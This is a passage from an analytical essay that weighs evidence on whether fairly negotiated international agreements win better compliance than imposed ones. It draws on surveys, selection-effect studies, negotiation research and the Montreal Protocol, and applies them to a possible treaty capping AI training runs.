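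Tokhi and colleagues offer their experiment on international officials as evidence against her. Between May and November 2021, they surveyed permanent staff at 35 international organisations, including the World Trade Organization, NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Of the 12,000 people on their list, 8.4 per cent responded, which is typical for this group. *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys* (2024) reports a rate of around 8 per cent among World Bank staff, which fell to around 5 per cent when the researchers offered a monetary incentive.

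The researchers randomly assigned each of the 978 officials who completed the experiment one of 16 descriptions of an invented organisation. The descriptions varied four features, each of which had two versions. The researchers measured expected compliance on a scale from −2 to 2 and counted "don't know" as 0.

| Feature | First version | Second version | Change in expected compliance with the second version |
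|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Naming and shaming | Economic sanctions | 0.170 |
| Decision-making | A few powerful members dominate | All members can take part | 0.145 |
| Monitoring | Members' own reports only | Several sources, including inspections | 0.076 (not significant) |
| Expertise | In-house staff only | Staff working with outside experts | 0.060 (not significant) |

The gain of 0.145 from open decision-making is only about 0.13 of a standard deviation, and the four features together explain 0.8 per cent of the variance in the officials' answers. The true effect of open decision-making could plausibly be between about 0.01 and 0.28, so the experiment can't establish that it matters more than inspections do. Without the "don't know" answers, the effect of open decision-making was statistically significant at the usual level in only some versions of the analysis, while the effect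 of sanctions remained significant in all of them.

These are predictions, so they can't settle Mayntz's question about why states actually comply. The officials may also be biased, since they work for bodies that value wide participation and could overrate its benefits. Those who read that a few powerful members dominated may have predicted poor compliance because they expected rules that favoured those members. If so, part of the effect reflects distributive rather than procedural fairness.

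Expectations also varied by field. At security organisations, 45 per cent of officials expected member states to comply barely or not at all, while almost 80 per cent at financial organisations expected them to comply or fully comply. A limit on AI training would probably have more in common with security agreements than with financial ones.

The paper is a draft from January 2024 with an unwritten conclusion, and no journal seems to have published it. *Why Do States Comply with International Institutions?*, which Tokhi, Binder and Tuncer-Ebetürk presented at a conference, covers the same experiment. Its abstract mentions the idea that legitimacy matters even more where an organisation's monitoring and enforcement are weak. If true, this would support premise 4, but the draft estimates each feature's effect separately and leaves combinations for later work, so the idea remains untested.

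### Two treaties with the same text

Suppose countries A and B are alike in size, wealth and AI industry. Each accepts a treaty with the same cap on training runs and the same quarterly inspections. A spent two years negotiating its treaty, while B received a finished text and had a month to sign it or lose its chip supply.

The two countries would probably comply equally well for the first few years. Inspectors visit both, few developers are close to the cap, and B's government still fears the threat. B might even be the more careful of the two.

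The first difference would probably be in how officials act, and it might be small. Suppose that in the third year a developer finds a way to split one very large training run among several data centres, each of which stays under the cap. The treaty has no rule on whether this counts as one run. Officials in A who took part in the talks know what the drafters were trying to prevent, and may tell the developer to stop. Officials in B have only the wording and little reason to read it strictly. Both governments could claim to be complying.

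Domestic politics could produce a larger difference between A and B after a change of government. In B, an opposition party can campaign against a treaty that foreigners wrote, and the party that signed it can only reply that it had no choice. In A, some of the people who negotiated the treaty would defend it, though a new government could ignore them. If B could by then buy its chips elsewhere, it might well withdraw, and other governments would excuse its withdrawal more readily than A's.

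The leaders' own sense of fairness would have mattered most at the start, when B's leader might have refused to sign, and would matter least by this stage, because the leaders who signed would probably have left office.

B could also keep its treaty for decades if inspections became routine, and A could break its own if the cap threatened its lead in AI. But if procedure affects compliance, a researcher who compared the two countries after two years would probably miss the effect.

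## How to tell whether fairness caused the compliance

Waiting longer would settle the question only because A and B are imaginary countries, identical except for how each treaty came about. Real governments choose which treaties to join and help decide what those treaties require. A fairly negotiated treaty may therefore have a high compliance rate because of a selection effect, in which the governments that joined already intended to do what it requires.

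### A hundred states

Suppose a limit on AI training would apply to 100 states. Sixty would stay under it without any treaty, perhaps because they have no large data centres, and the other 40 would exceed it. Negotiators draw up a fair, voluntary treaty. The 60 join because they don't have to change anything. Ten of the other 40 also join, enjoy the good publicity and ignore the limit. Of the 70 members, 60 comply, which is a rate of 86 per cent, but no state has changed its behaviour.

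Now suppose that a few powerful governments impose the same limit on all 100 states. Twelve of the 40 unwilling states give in and 28 defy it. The compliance rate is only 72 per cent, but 12 states have changed their behaviour.

If the fair treaty had also persuaded 12 of the unwilling states to join and comply, it would have changed as much behaviour as the imposed rule. Its compliance rate would have been 88 per cent, almost the same as when it persuaded nobody.

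| Arrangement | States covered | States that comply | Compliance rate | States that changed their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treaty that persuades nobody | 70 | 60 | 86% | 0 |
| Fair treaty that persuades 12 states | 82 | 72 | 88% | 12 |
| Imposed rule | 100 | 72 | 72% | 12 |

Comparing members with non-members can be even more misleading. When the fair treaty persuades nobody, 86 per cent of its members stay under the limit and none of the 30 non-members do. A researcher who took that gap as the treaty's effect would wrongly conclude that the treaty had caused a large change in behaviour.

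Real treaties also have many members like the 60 willing states. Raustiala points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges many states to do what they already do, which is not to develop or use nuclear weapons.

### Why most states keep most treaties

In 1993 the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally comply with their treaties and that most breaches are not deliberate. They attributed breaches to ambiguous treaty language, limited government capacity, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. For example, a ministry with two overworked officials might miss a reporting deadline, or a government might honestly misread a vague clause. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes call poor performance "a problem to be solved by mutual consultation and analysis".

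Downs and colleagues call this the managerial school. Its members recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They distrust punishment because sanctions work mainly against weak states and only major powers can impose them alone, which makes them look illegitimate. They also argue that retaliating over a minor breach may start a long exchange of reprisals and alienate a government whose support is needed later.

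The managerial school's explanation of compliance doesn't depend on fairness, even though it recommends consultation and neutral dispute settlement, which are also part of procedural fairness. If breaches come from ambiguity and incapacity, a dictated treaty with a clear text and generous technical help should also achieve compliance. Incapacity is unlikely to explain breaches by the companies that train the largest AI models, though they might well exploit an ambiguous limit.

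Downs and colleagues, of the enforcement school, accept that the compliance record is good but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to keep breaking.

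The claim that deeper agreements need heavier punishments rests on a mathematical model. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and both would gain if both cut them. In any single period, though, each does better by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country therefore threatens to suspend the treaty for a number of periods if the other cheats. The threat works only if the cheating country would lose more from the suspension than it gained by cheating.

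In their example, a threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to maintain a 5 per cent cut. Even if each country threatens never to cooperate again, the deepest cut they can maintain is about 37 per cent. These figures depend on Downs and colleagues' assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent. The model also assumes that governments act only out of self-interest, so it can't rule out that a sense of obligation would make a deeper treaty hold.

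### A test of selection

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much of a treaty's compliance record is due to the kind of state that joins it. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) does this for Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. For instance, they may not stop an importer from buying foreign currency to pay a supplier. The IMF neither directly rewards governments for accepting the article nor punishes them for refusing.

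In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted the article were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments than those that had not, after she controlled for measurable differences. She argued that acceptance raises expectations, so a government that later breaks its promise damages its reputation.

Von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with about 76 per cent for non-signatories. But much of the change came before governments signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signature, from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually encouraged governments to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign. After controlling for other measurable factors, von Stein couldn't statistically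 distinguish governments in the four years before signing from those that had already signed.

Some of the reasons for signing are also hard to measure, such as how firmly a government believes in open markets. A government with that belief is more likely both to sign and to leave payments unrestricted. Von Stein used a model that estimates the influence of such hidden factors, and concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments once the reasons for signing were taken into account.

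*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and restrain them later, for example when a financial crisis makes restrictions tempting. It also criticises von Stein's statistical method for its strong assumptions, and finds that selection explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's. If a government lifts its restrictions so that it can sign, the treaty has changed its behaviour before it joins, and a study that counts only changes after signature will miss that effect.

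The size of Article VIII's effect is therefore still in dispute, but Simmons and Hopkins agree that selection bias is a problem. It may be worse for fairly made treaties. A fair negotiation lets states refuse freely, so those that don't intend to comply are more likely to stay out. Fair treaties would have higher compliance rates than imposed ones even if fairness made no state more likely to comply.

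### Negotiations coded for fairness

The political scientists Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman have tried to measure fairness in past negotiations. Their coders use historical accounts to score how closely the negotiators followed four principles: transparency, fair representation, fair treatment and voluntary agreement. Albin and Druckman then test whether talks with higher scores had better outcomes.

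Studies of the link between fairness and effectiveness have produced different results for arms control, trade and the environment. In arms control, *Bargaining over Weapons* found the link in its ten two-party negotiations but not in its ten multiparty ones.

*Procedures matter* (Albin and Druckman, 2014) found very strong links between procedural fairness and outcomes in 22 trade negotiations, whether they involved two parties or many. Distributive fairness affected the outcome only where negotiators also followed fair procedures. But *Negotiating effectively* (Albin and Druckman, 2017) found that in environmental talks, procedural fairness helped when many parties took part and hindered when there were only two.

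| Field | Cases | Talks between two parties | Talks among many parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 20 | More effective, mainly because of half the cases | No clear link |
| Trade | 22 | More effective | More effective |
| Environment | 20 | Less effective | More effective |

There is no obvious reason why fair procedure would help two governments agree on weapons but hinder them on pollution. Some of the differences may be due to chance. With only ten cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and one or two unusual negotiations can change it a great deal. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that fairness would matter more in talks between Washington and Beijing than in a global negotiation.

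These studies also don't measure compliance. Albin and Druckman define effectiveness in the environmental talks by how many parties and issues the agreement covered, how comprehensive it was and how quickly the negotiators reached it. A treaty could do well on all of these measures even if its members later broke it.

*Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes* (Wagner and Druckman, 2010) did count the years that agreements stayed in force without violations. It used American diplomatic records of eleven negotiations between 1938 and 1955, including those over a trade deal with Turkey, airfields in Portugal and Saudi Arabia, and the treaty that restored Austria's independence. Procedural fairness helped explain the link between negotiators' efforts to solve shared problems and how long the agreements lasted. This comes closer to testing compliance, but it relies on eleven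 cases with good records, and those records give only the American account.

### Peace agreements after civil wars

Civil war settlements are a harder test, because the parties have recently been killing each other and a breach can restart the fighting. Druckman and Albin, in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements* (2011), studied 16 such agreements, most from the early 1990s. George Downs and Stephen Stedman had already rated how well the parties implemented each agreement, from failure to success. Druckman and Albin then scored how central four principles of distributive fairness were to each agreement's terms: equality, proportionality, compensation and need.

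Agreements with fairer terms were better implemented, with a correlation of 0.56. The difficulty of the conflict correlated somewhat more strongly with implementation, at −0.65. Downs and Stedman measured difficulty by factors such as the number of armed parties and the presence of hostile neighbouring states. When Druckman and Albin controlled for it, the correlation between fair terms and implementation fell to 0.46, which is not significant at the usual level in so small a sample. The principle of equality accounted for nearly all of the link. It had a correlation of 0.76 with implementation, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for the other three principles.

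Druckman and Albin also made two changes to the data that favoured their hypothesis. They left out Rwanda, where an agreement with many fair terms had failed, because they thought the agreement was coerced and its fairness false. They reclassified El Salvador, where few principles of fairness were central, from a success to a partial success because promised social and economic reforms had not happened. Both decisions are defensible, and the correlation for equality is still 0.76 with Rwanda included. But the correlation for fair terms as a whole is lower without the changes.

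The companion study, *Equality Matters* (Albin and Druckman, 2012), examined how the parties had negotiated. Agreements from fairer negotiations tended to be more durable, with a correlation of 0.58. But fairer negotiations also tended to produce more equal terms, and when Albin and Druckman controlled for equality, the correlation between procedural fairness and durability fell to 0.24.

A supporter of fair procedure could reply that the talks mattered because they produced terms both sides could accept. That is a benefit, but it differs from the one in premises 1 and 2, where a party complies with a rule it dislikes because it had a fair hearing. If equal terms are what make an agreement last, a mediator might get the same result by imposing them.

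Two African settlements suggest that an agreement on equal terms can succeed whether or not mediators pressure the parties. In 1979 British mediators tightly controlled the talks that led to Zimbabwe's independence. The two sides never negotiated directly, and the British threatened to recognise the existing government if its opponents refused to make concessions. In the talks that ended Mozambique's war in 1992, four mediators with no power to threaten or reward anyone worked to build trust between the sides. Equality was central to both agreements, and the parties implemented both successfully. In Rwanda, however, outside governments pressed hard-liners to accept an equal split of the army's command, and the settlement collapsed. Equal terms may therefore not be enough to save every agreement.

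Later studies also examined whether the societies became more peaceful. Across 16 agreements, Wagner and Druckman found that procedural fairness was linked to later reconciliation through the agreement's stability. *Justice matters* (Druckman and Wagner, 2019) extended the work to 50 agreements and followed each society for eight years. The results fit a sequence in which fair talks lead to fair terms, fair terms to a stable agreement, and stability to lasting peace. Fair treatment and transparency in the talks accounted for the effect of procedure.

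Fifty cases are much better than eleven, and they are probably the best evidence that fair negotiations come before durable agreements. They are weaker evidence that fair negotiations cause agreements to last, because parties who are tired of fighting may both negotiate decently and keep their word. In the original 16 cases, negotiators tended to follow fair procedures less in more difficult conflicts. Coders who know how a war ended may also see more fairness in talks that succeeded, though independent coders largely agreed on their scores.

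### Whether strict treaties lose members

Fair procedure might also help by persuading more states to join, but negotiators may have to weaken the treaty to get them. Downs and colleagues cite a plan to protect the Mediterranean that won consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution increased. Political scientists call this trade-off the dilemma of depth versus participation.

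In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues looked for this trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded which features each text contained and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006. They estimated each feature's effect on ratification while holding the others constant.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
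|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Aid to all members | +79% |
| Aid to developing countries | +648% |

The trade-off seems to exist for numerical targets but not for monitoring or enforcement. A limit on the computation in a training run is a numerical target, so it might discourage some states from joining. Procedures for settling disputes, the feature closest to procedural fairness, were associated with more ratifications. Aid to developing countries had by far the largest effect, so the ozone treaty's fund for poorer members may have mattered more to them than their say in its decisions.

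The finding on enforcement is less reassuring than it looks. Bernauer and colleagues say they can't rule out that most monitoring and enforcement provisions in these treaties are little more than nominal. States may not mind a clause they never expect anyone to use, but they would find it harder to ignore foreign inspectors in a data centre. The sample also leaves out problems on which negotiators failed to produce any treaty, and strict provisions may have reduced support most on those problems.

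Ratifications also measure only participation, so the ten states that join and ignore the limit in the hundred-state example would count as ten more.

### What a convincing test would need

The cleanest test would assign fair hearings at random. Suppose a regulator is drafting a reporting rule for several hundred data-centre operators. It picks half of them at random, hears their comments, revises the draft and explains its decisions to them. It then applies the same final rule to all the operators and inspects them equally. The two halves would be alike on average, so a clear difference in compliance would probably come from the hearing.

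Even this test would need many participants. If 70 per cent of operators without a hearing complied and 80 per cent of those with one did, the regulator would need about 290 operators in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. There are fewer than 200 states in the world, and only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so nobody could run such an experiment on the limits that matter most.

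For treaties, the best available comparison may be between states that helped write a treaty and states that joined it later, because both groups face the same terms, monitoring and penalties on paper. The states that helped write it might still have been more willing to comply from the start, so a researcher would need to know how both groups behaved long before the talks began. If von Stein had looked only at the years after signature, she would have missed the fall in restrictions that came before signature.

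The researcher would also need to estimate what each state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions at signing or a projection of the earlier trend. For AI, the projection would be the safer choice if training runs were growing quickly, since a cap that looked loose at signing might become strict within two years. The study should include states that stayed out of the treaty. It should also rely on inspections or other independent evidence, because the Soviet Union reported false whaling figures, and a study that trusted them would have recorded compliance.

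The rule must also become disadvantageous to follow, or easy to break, during the study, because Hurd's three motives for obeying lead to the same behavior until then. Comparing the two groups would be most informative after larger training runs had become valuable or after inspections had lapsed.

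## Whether citizens want their country to keep fair agreements

Survey experiments, mostly about climate agreements, test whether voters would punish a government for breaking an agreement they consider fair. Researchers cannot assign treaties to governments at random, so they randomly assign descriptions of treaties to citizens.

Voters would restrain a government that was tempted to cheat on an agreement only if they wanted it to keep the agreement even when doing so puts their country at a disadvantage. This attitude is easily confused with two weaker ones, which are thinking that an international body has the right to make rules and wanting one's country to join an agreement. A voter might trust the agency that oversees a cap on AI training runs and be glad that her government signed up, but still want her government to ignore the cap five years later, when a rival country is about to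 take the lead.

### How the experiments work

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a short text and then ask everyone the same question. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Each participant chooses between two invented agreements whose cost, number of members and other features are drawn at random. Thousands of these choices show how much each feature changes the chance that people pick an agreement. If they pick 55 per cent of the agreements with independent inspectors and 45 per cent of those without, inspectors raise that chance by 10 percentage points.

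In a conjoint experiment, a participant who dislikes both of the agreements shown still has to pick one. Participants therefore choose half of all the agreements they see, even if they would rather have none. Their choices show which features they prefer, but researchers need a separate question to find out whether they want an agreement at all.

### Confidence in international bodies

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) provides the clearest test of procedure. In late 2016 the researchers surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read one favourable sentence about the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence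 in the organisation from 0 to 10, the study's measure of perceived legitimacy.

| What the sentence said about the organisation | Gain in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| It benefits democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions openly | 0.425 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.368 |
| It gives members an equal say | 0.256 |

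All six sentences had statistically significant effects, but the one about an equal say had the smallest. The largest gain, 0.528, is about the size of the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group, and an equal say raised confidence by roughly half that much. Openness, also part of a fair procedure, raised it more than an equal say did. When Dellmuth and colleagues looked at security, economic and climate bodies separately, an equal say had no significant effect on confidence in any of them, though the smaller samples made real effects harder to detect.

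The control group read nothing, so part of each gain may come from reading anything good about the organisation. That would not explain why an equal say came last. But Dellmuth and colleagues used only favourable sentences, and people usually react more strongly to bad news than to good. News that a few powerful states had dictated a rule might reduce confidence by more than news of an equal say increases it.

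Outside experiments, most citizens hear about these procedures from politicians. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, extended the experiment to regional bodies such as the European Union and the African Union, and again found that information about procedure affected confidence. They quote Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, who in 2010 dismissed the G20 as "a self-appointed group". If a few chip-producing countries wrote the world's AI limits, opponents could say the same of them. Opponents could also say it, less accurately, if sixty governments had negotiated the limits, and few voters would know enough to correct them.

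Voters may also care less than diplomats about formal control. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) asked Germans and Americans about climate bodies with different amounts of authority. Some bodies could decide by majority vote, so a country might be outvoted, and some could make decisions that automatically took effect in member countries. Neither feature significantly reduced perceived legitimacy on average, although participants understood that more international authority meant less national control. People who thought well of a body's procedures and results also tended to see it as more legitimate. But this is a correlation between opinions, so either could cause the other, as in the surveys about the police.

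### Wanting to join

In Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, the question was which agreements people would support. The conjoint experiment covered 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, each of whom made four choices between pairs of climate agreements. An earlier version of the paper, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), gives these effects:

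| Feature of the agreement | Compared with | Change in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs households 1% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP | −10 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions | Only rich countries pay | +5 to +7 |
| 80 countries take part | 20 countries | +9 |
| 160 countries take part | 20 countries | +15 |
| Medium sanction for missing targets | No sanction | −2 |
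| High sanction for missing targets | No sanction | −5 |

Cost mattered most to participants. For an average American household, a cost of 1 per cent of GDP meant $107 a month. The preferred way of sharing the burden raised support about as much as a saving of $27 to $37 a month. Participants liked an agreement in which rich countries paid more than poor ones about as much as one based on emissions, and they disliked one in which poor countries paid nothing. They therefore did not simply favour the split that was cheapest for them or most generous to poor countries. Low sanctions made an agreement more attractive in France and Germany but not in Britain or the United States.

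How countries divide the costs is a matter of distributive fairness. The feature closest to procedural fairness was who would monitor the agreement. People preferred an independent commission to governments that monitored themselves. Bechtel and Scheve attribute this mainly to people wanting the agreement to work. But support fell among people with little enthusiasm for climate cooperation if the monitor was the United Nations or Greenpeace. Bechtel and Scheve suggest these people expected such monitors to push for larger emissions cuts. If so, a monitor's neutrality matters most to those who dislike the rule, and AI inspectors recruited from a group that campaigns against AI might cause the same resentment.

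Better design also turned majority rejection of an agreement into majority acceptance in three of the four countries, according to *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), a summary from Stanford University. In the United States, support rose from 29 to 47 per cent.

In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested procedure more directly. In late 2016 they ran a conjoint experiment with 3,000 people in Chinese cities and 3,007 in the United States. The agreements varied in whether each country set its own carbon tax, set it after consulting the others, or decided jointly with them. People in both samples preferred joint decisions.

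This may be evidence that people value fair procedure, but they could also have chosen a joint decision because it limits what other countries can do. Someone who only wanted to stop China or the United States from setting a very low tax would choose it too. The experiment also offered complete freedom as the alternative to deciding together and did not include an imposed agreement, which might be the alternative to a negotiated AI limit. It shows that people will give up some national control to get a common rule, which fits the findings of Anderson and colleagues, but it does not show how they would react if their country had no say.

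### Wanting to keep an agreement

Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, describes experiments that he and Michael Tomz ran in the United States on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord in which each country sets its own non-binding target. Support for policies to control emissions was much higher among participants who read that the United States had joined. Even a voluntary promise therefore seems to make people more willing to accept the measures needed to keep it.

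*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, a later study by Tingley and Tomz, examined what people would think of a government that broke its promise. Its 2,884 American participants, surveyed in 2018, read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent. In some versions the country then passed no new laws, in others it passed laws that would cut emissions by 5 per cent, and in the rest it made the full cut. Half the participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

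| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Few people approved of a government that did nothing. Without criticism from abroad, a government that made a 5 per cent cut, a fifth of what it had promised, had an approval rating only 9 points lower than one that kept its word. The gap grew to about 30 points if other countries criticised the government only when it fell short. Criticism reduced approval of the 5 per cent cut by 15 points among Republicans and 24 points among Democrats.

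A government can limit this damage. When it admitted that its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more, criticism of the 5 per cent cut reduced approval by 8 points instead of 22. Telling other countries not to meddle did little to help. Tingley and Tomz point out that the public might not accept apologies indefinitely.

Citizens' leniency toward partial compliance is more worrying for AI than for climate, because even a fifth of a promised emissions cut reduces emissions. A government that enforced a cap on nine AI developers but let a tenth exceed it might have prevented nothing, yet its voters could still give it most of the credit for compliance. Foreign criticism would not protect against a training run that other governments didn't know about.

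These experiments come closest to measuring whether people want their country to keep an agreement even when that requires sacrifice, but they did not vary how the agreement was made. The Paris Agreement gives each government about as much say over its own commitment as possible. Participants might have disapproved just as strongly if the United States had broken a promise made under pressure, or they might have excused it. The approval figures also don't separate respect for promises from a preference for lower emissions.

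### When other countries cheat

A fairly made agreement would be fragile if voters abandoned it as soon as another country fell short. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested this by telling some participants how coal use had changed in their own country and elsewhere before they chose between agreements. This information had almost no effect on Chinese participants' preferences. In one comparison, learning that Britain had burned more coal lowered the chance of choosing the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but it stayed above 75 per cent. Americans who read that China's emissions had risen became keener to include China.

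Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer conclude that other countries' failures do not undermine public support. Consistent with this, Tingley and Tomz had earlier found little enthusiasm in 26 countries for matching one's own effort to that of others. But Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's conjoint experiment could not easily have detected a general loss of support, because participants had to choose one climate agreement from each pair even if news of the failures had made them less willing to accept any.

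Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, avoided this problem by asking people directly whether they approved of a carbon tax in their own country. Among 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain, 53 per cent approved if their country acted alone and 59 per cent if other major economies acted too. The difference almost disappeared when participants read that the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging consequences of climate change. Participants also thought the costs would be shared more fairly if other countries acted too.

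The two sets of results are compatible if other countries' behaviour affects how much people will pay but has little effect on the kind of agreement they prefer. Other countries' behaviour would probably matter more for AI, because a country that stops its own large training runs may gain very little if a rival continues, whereas burning less coal makes the air at home cleaner whatever other countries do. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer treat concern about other countries' contributions as still important in trade and security.

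### From opinions to governments

All of these participants read about the agreement moments before they gave their opinion. Tingley and Tomz also based their main results on people who had answered at least 80 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly. Real voters may never hear that their government has missed a target, and they judge politicians on many other issues. Tingley and Tomz acknowledge that foreign criticism might have had less effect if they had asked about approval of politicians instead of policies.

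The later history of the Paris Agreement shows how weak the pressure can be. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, and it rejoined in 2021 under his successor. Trump won the 2024 election and ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. A fair say in the commitment and public dislike of inaction were not enough to keep the country in. However, leaving an agreement is different from secretly breaking it, and many other issues affected the election.

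In China, where voters can't remove the leadership, opinion is also hard to measure. In Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's experiment, most Chinese participants read that their country's coal use had risen, then answered incorrectly when asked whether it had. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suspect that the political climate affected these answers. Excluding these participants did not change the results much, but answers about whether China should keep an unpopular treaty might be even less reliable.

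Polls on support for an international AI treaty measure whether people want their country to join. A large majority in favour would help a government to sign, but it would be weak evidence of what voters would tolerate once the treaty began to cause economic losses. These losses would be less visible than a monthly energy bill, because they would mostly be products and growth that never arrived. Voters might accept them more readily for that reason, or might notice them only when a rival country had the products first.

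A survey could test directly whether fair procedure makes voters less forgiving of a breach. Half the participants would read that their government had helped write a cap on training runs, and the other half would read that foreign governments had dictated the same cap. Within each half, some would read that their government kept to the cap while a rival gained a lead, and others would read that it secretly allowed a larger run. If voters care about procedure in the way the argument requires, the government should lose more approval for breaking a cap it helped write than for breaking one that foreign governments dictated.

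Suppose a breach reduced approval by 30 points if the cap was negotiated and by 20 if it was dictated. Researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or just over 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference. That is fewer than the 8,500 people in Bechtel and Scheve's climate study.

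## How the Montreal Protocol combined a shared vote, money, later deadlines and trade penalties

Supporters of fair agreements can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has lasted almost forty years and ended the sale of some very profitable products. The treaty limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty has 198 parties, and they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

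The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries later deadlines, money and a share of control over the rules. Its members also refused to trade controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. The treaty therefore combined the two approaches in the first section's example, consultation and a threat to cut off supplies, which makes it weaker evidence that fairness works than the concessions alone would suggest.

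### The four components

Under Article 5 of the treaty, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled substances could delay its cuts by ten years. It could even increase its use in the meantime (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). Because the threshold was per person, populous countries could use large amounts and still qualify. China, with about 1.1 billion people in 1990, could have used some 340,000 tonnes a year, roughly a third of the CFCs the whole world used in the mid-1980s.

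Article 4 required members to ban imports of controlled substances from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-member could avoid the ban by joining or by showing the members that it was complying with the protocol's limits.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed Article 10, which created the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into the fund, and it covers the extra cost of compliance for developing countries. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $1 million on new equipment but would save $200,000 on materials, the extra cost would be $800,000. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries approves the fund's projects.

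The London meeting also changed the voting rules. Under the 1987 text, two-thirds of the parties could tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty, but only if they accounted for at least half of total consumption. The largest users, most of them rich, could therefore block any change. Since London, the two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones, and the Fund's committee follows the same rule. The tighter limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties nearly always decide by consensus, so the double majority matters mainly because each group knows it can block the other.

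| Component | What it does | What kind of measure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Double majority | Lets developing and developed countries block each other's proposals | Procedural fairness |
| Later deadlines | Delays the costs for countries that did least to cause the damage | Distributive fairness |
| Multilateral Fund | Makes rich countries pay for poorer countries' cuts | Payment and distributive fairness |
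| Trade ban | Cuts non-members off from members' chemicals and markets | Coercion |

The Fund is hard to classify because the same payment can be compensation or an inducement. An Indian minister might have thought that rich countries owed the money because their industries had caused the damage, or might simply have wanted India to be paid well for signing. Only the double majority, which also governs the Fund, is clearly about fairness in how the parties make decisions, which is the kind of fairness premise 1 depends on.

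### What brought China and India in

The dates on which large developing countries joined give some idea of which components mattered.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1988 | Mexico joins |
| March 1990 | Brazil joins |
| June 1990 | The London meeting agrees on the Fund and the new voting rule |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |

Brazil joined the original Montreal Protocol before the Multilateral Fund existed. DeSombre dates its entry to 1992, but that was when Brazil accepted the London amendment.

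The 1987 text included both the later deadlines and the trade ban, but neither persuaded China or India to join. DeSombre explains that the ban worked best against countries that had to import their chemicals. China and India could make their own, and if they had stayed out, they could have supplied other non-members and formed a rival trading bloc. Their membership mattered because forecasters expected them to account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

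China joined one year after the London meeting, and India joined two years after it. The parties agreed to both the funding and the new voting rule at that meeting, so the dates alone don't show whether the funding or the voting rule mattered more.

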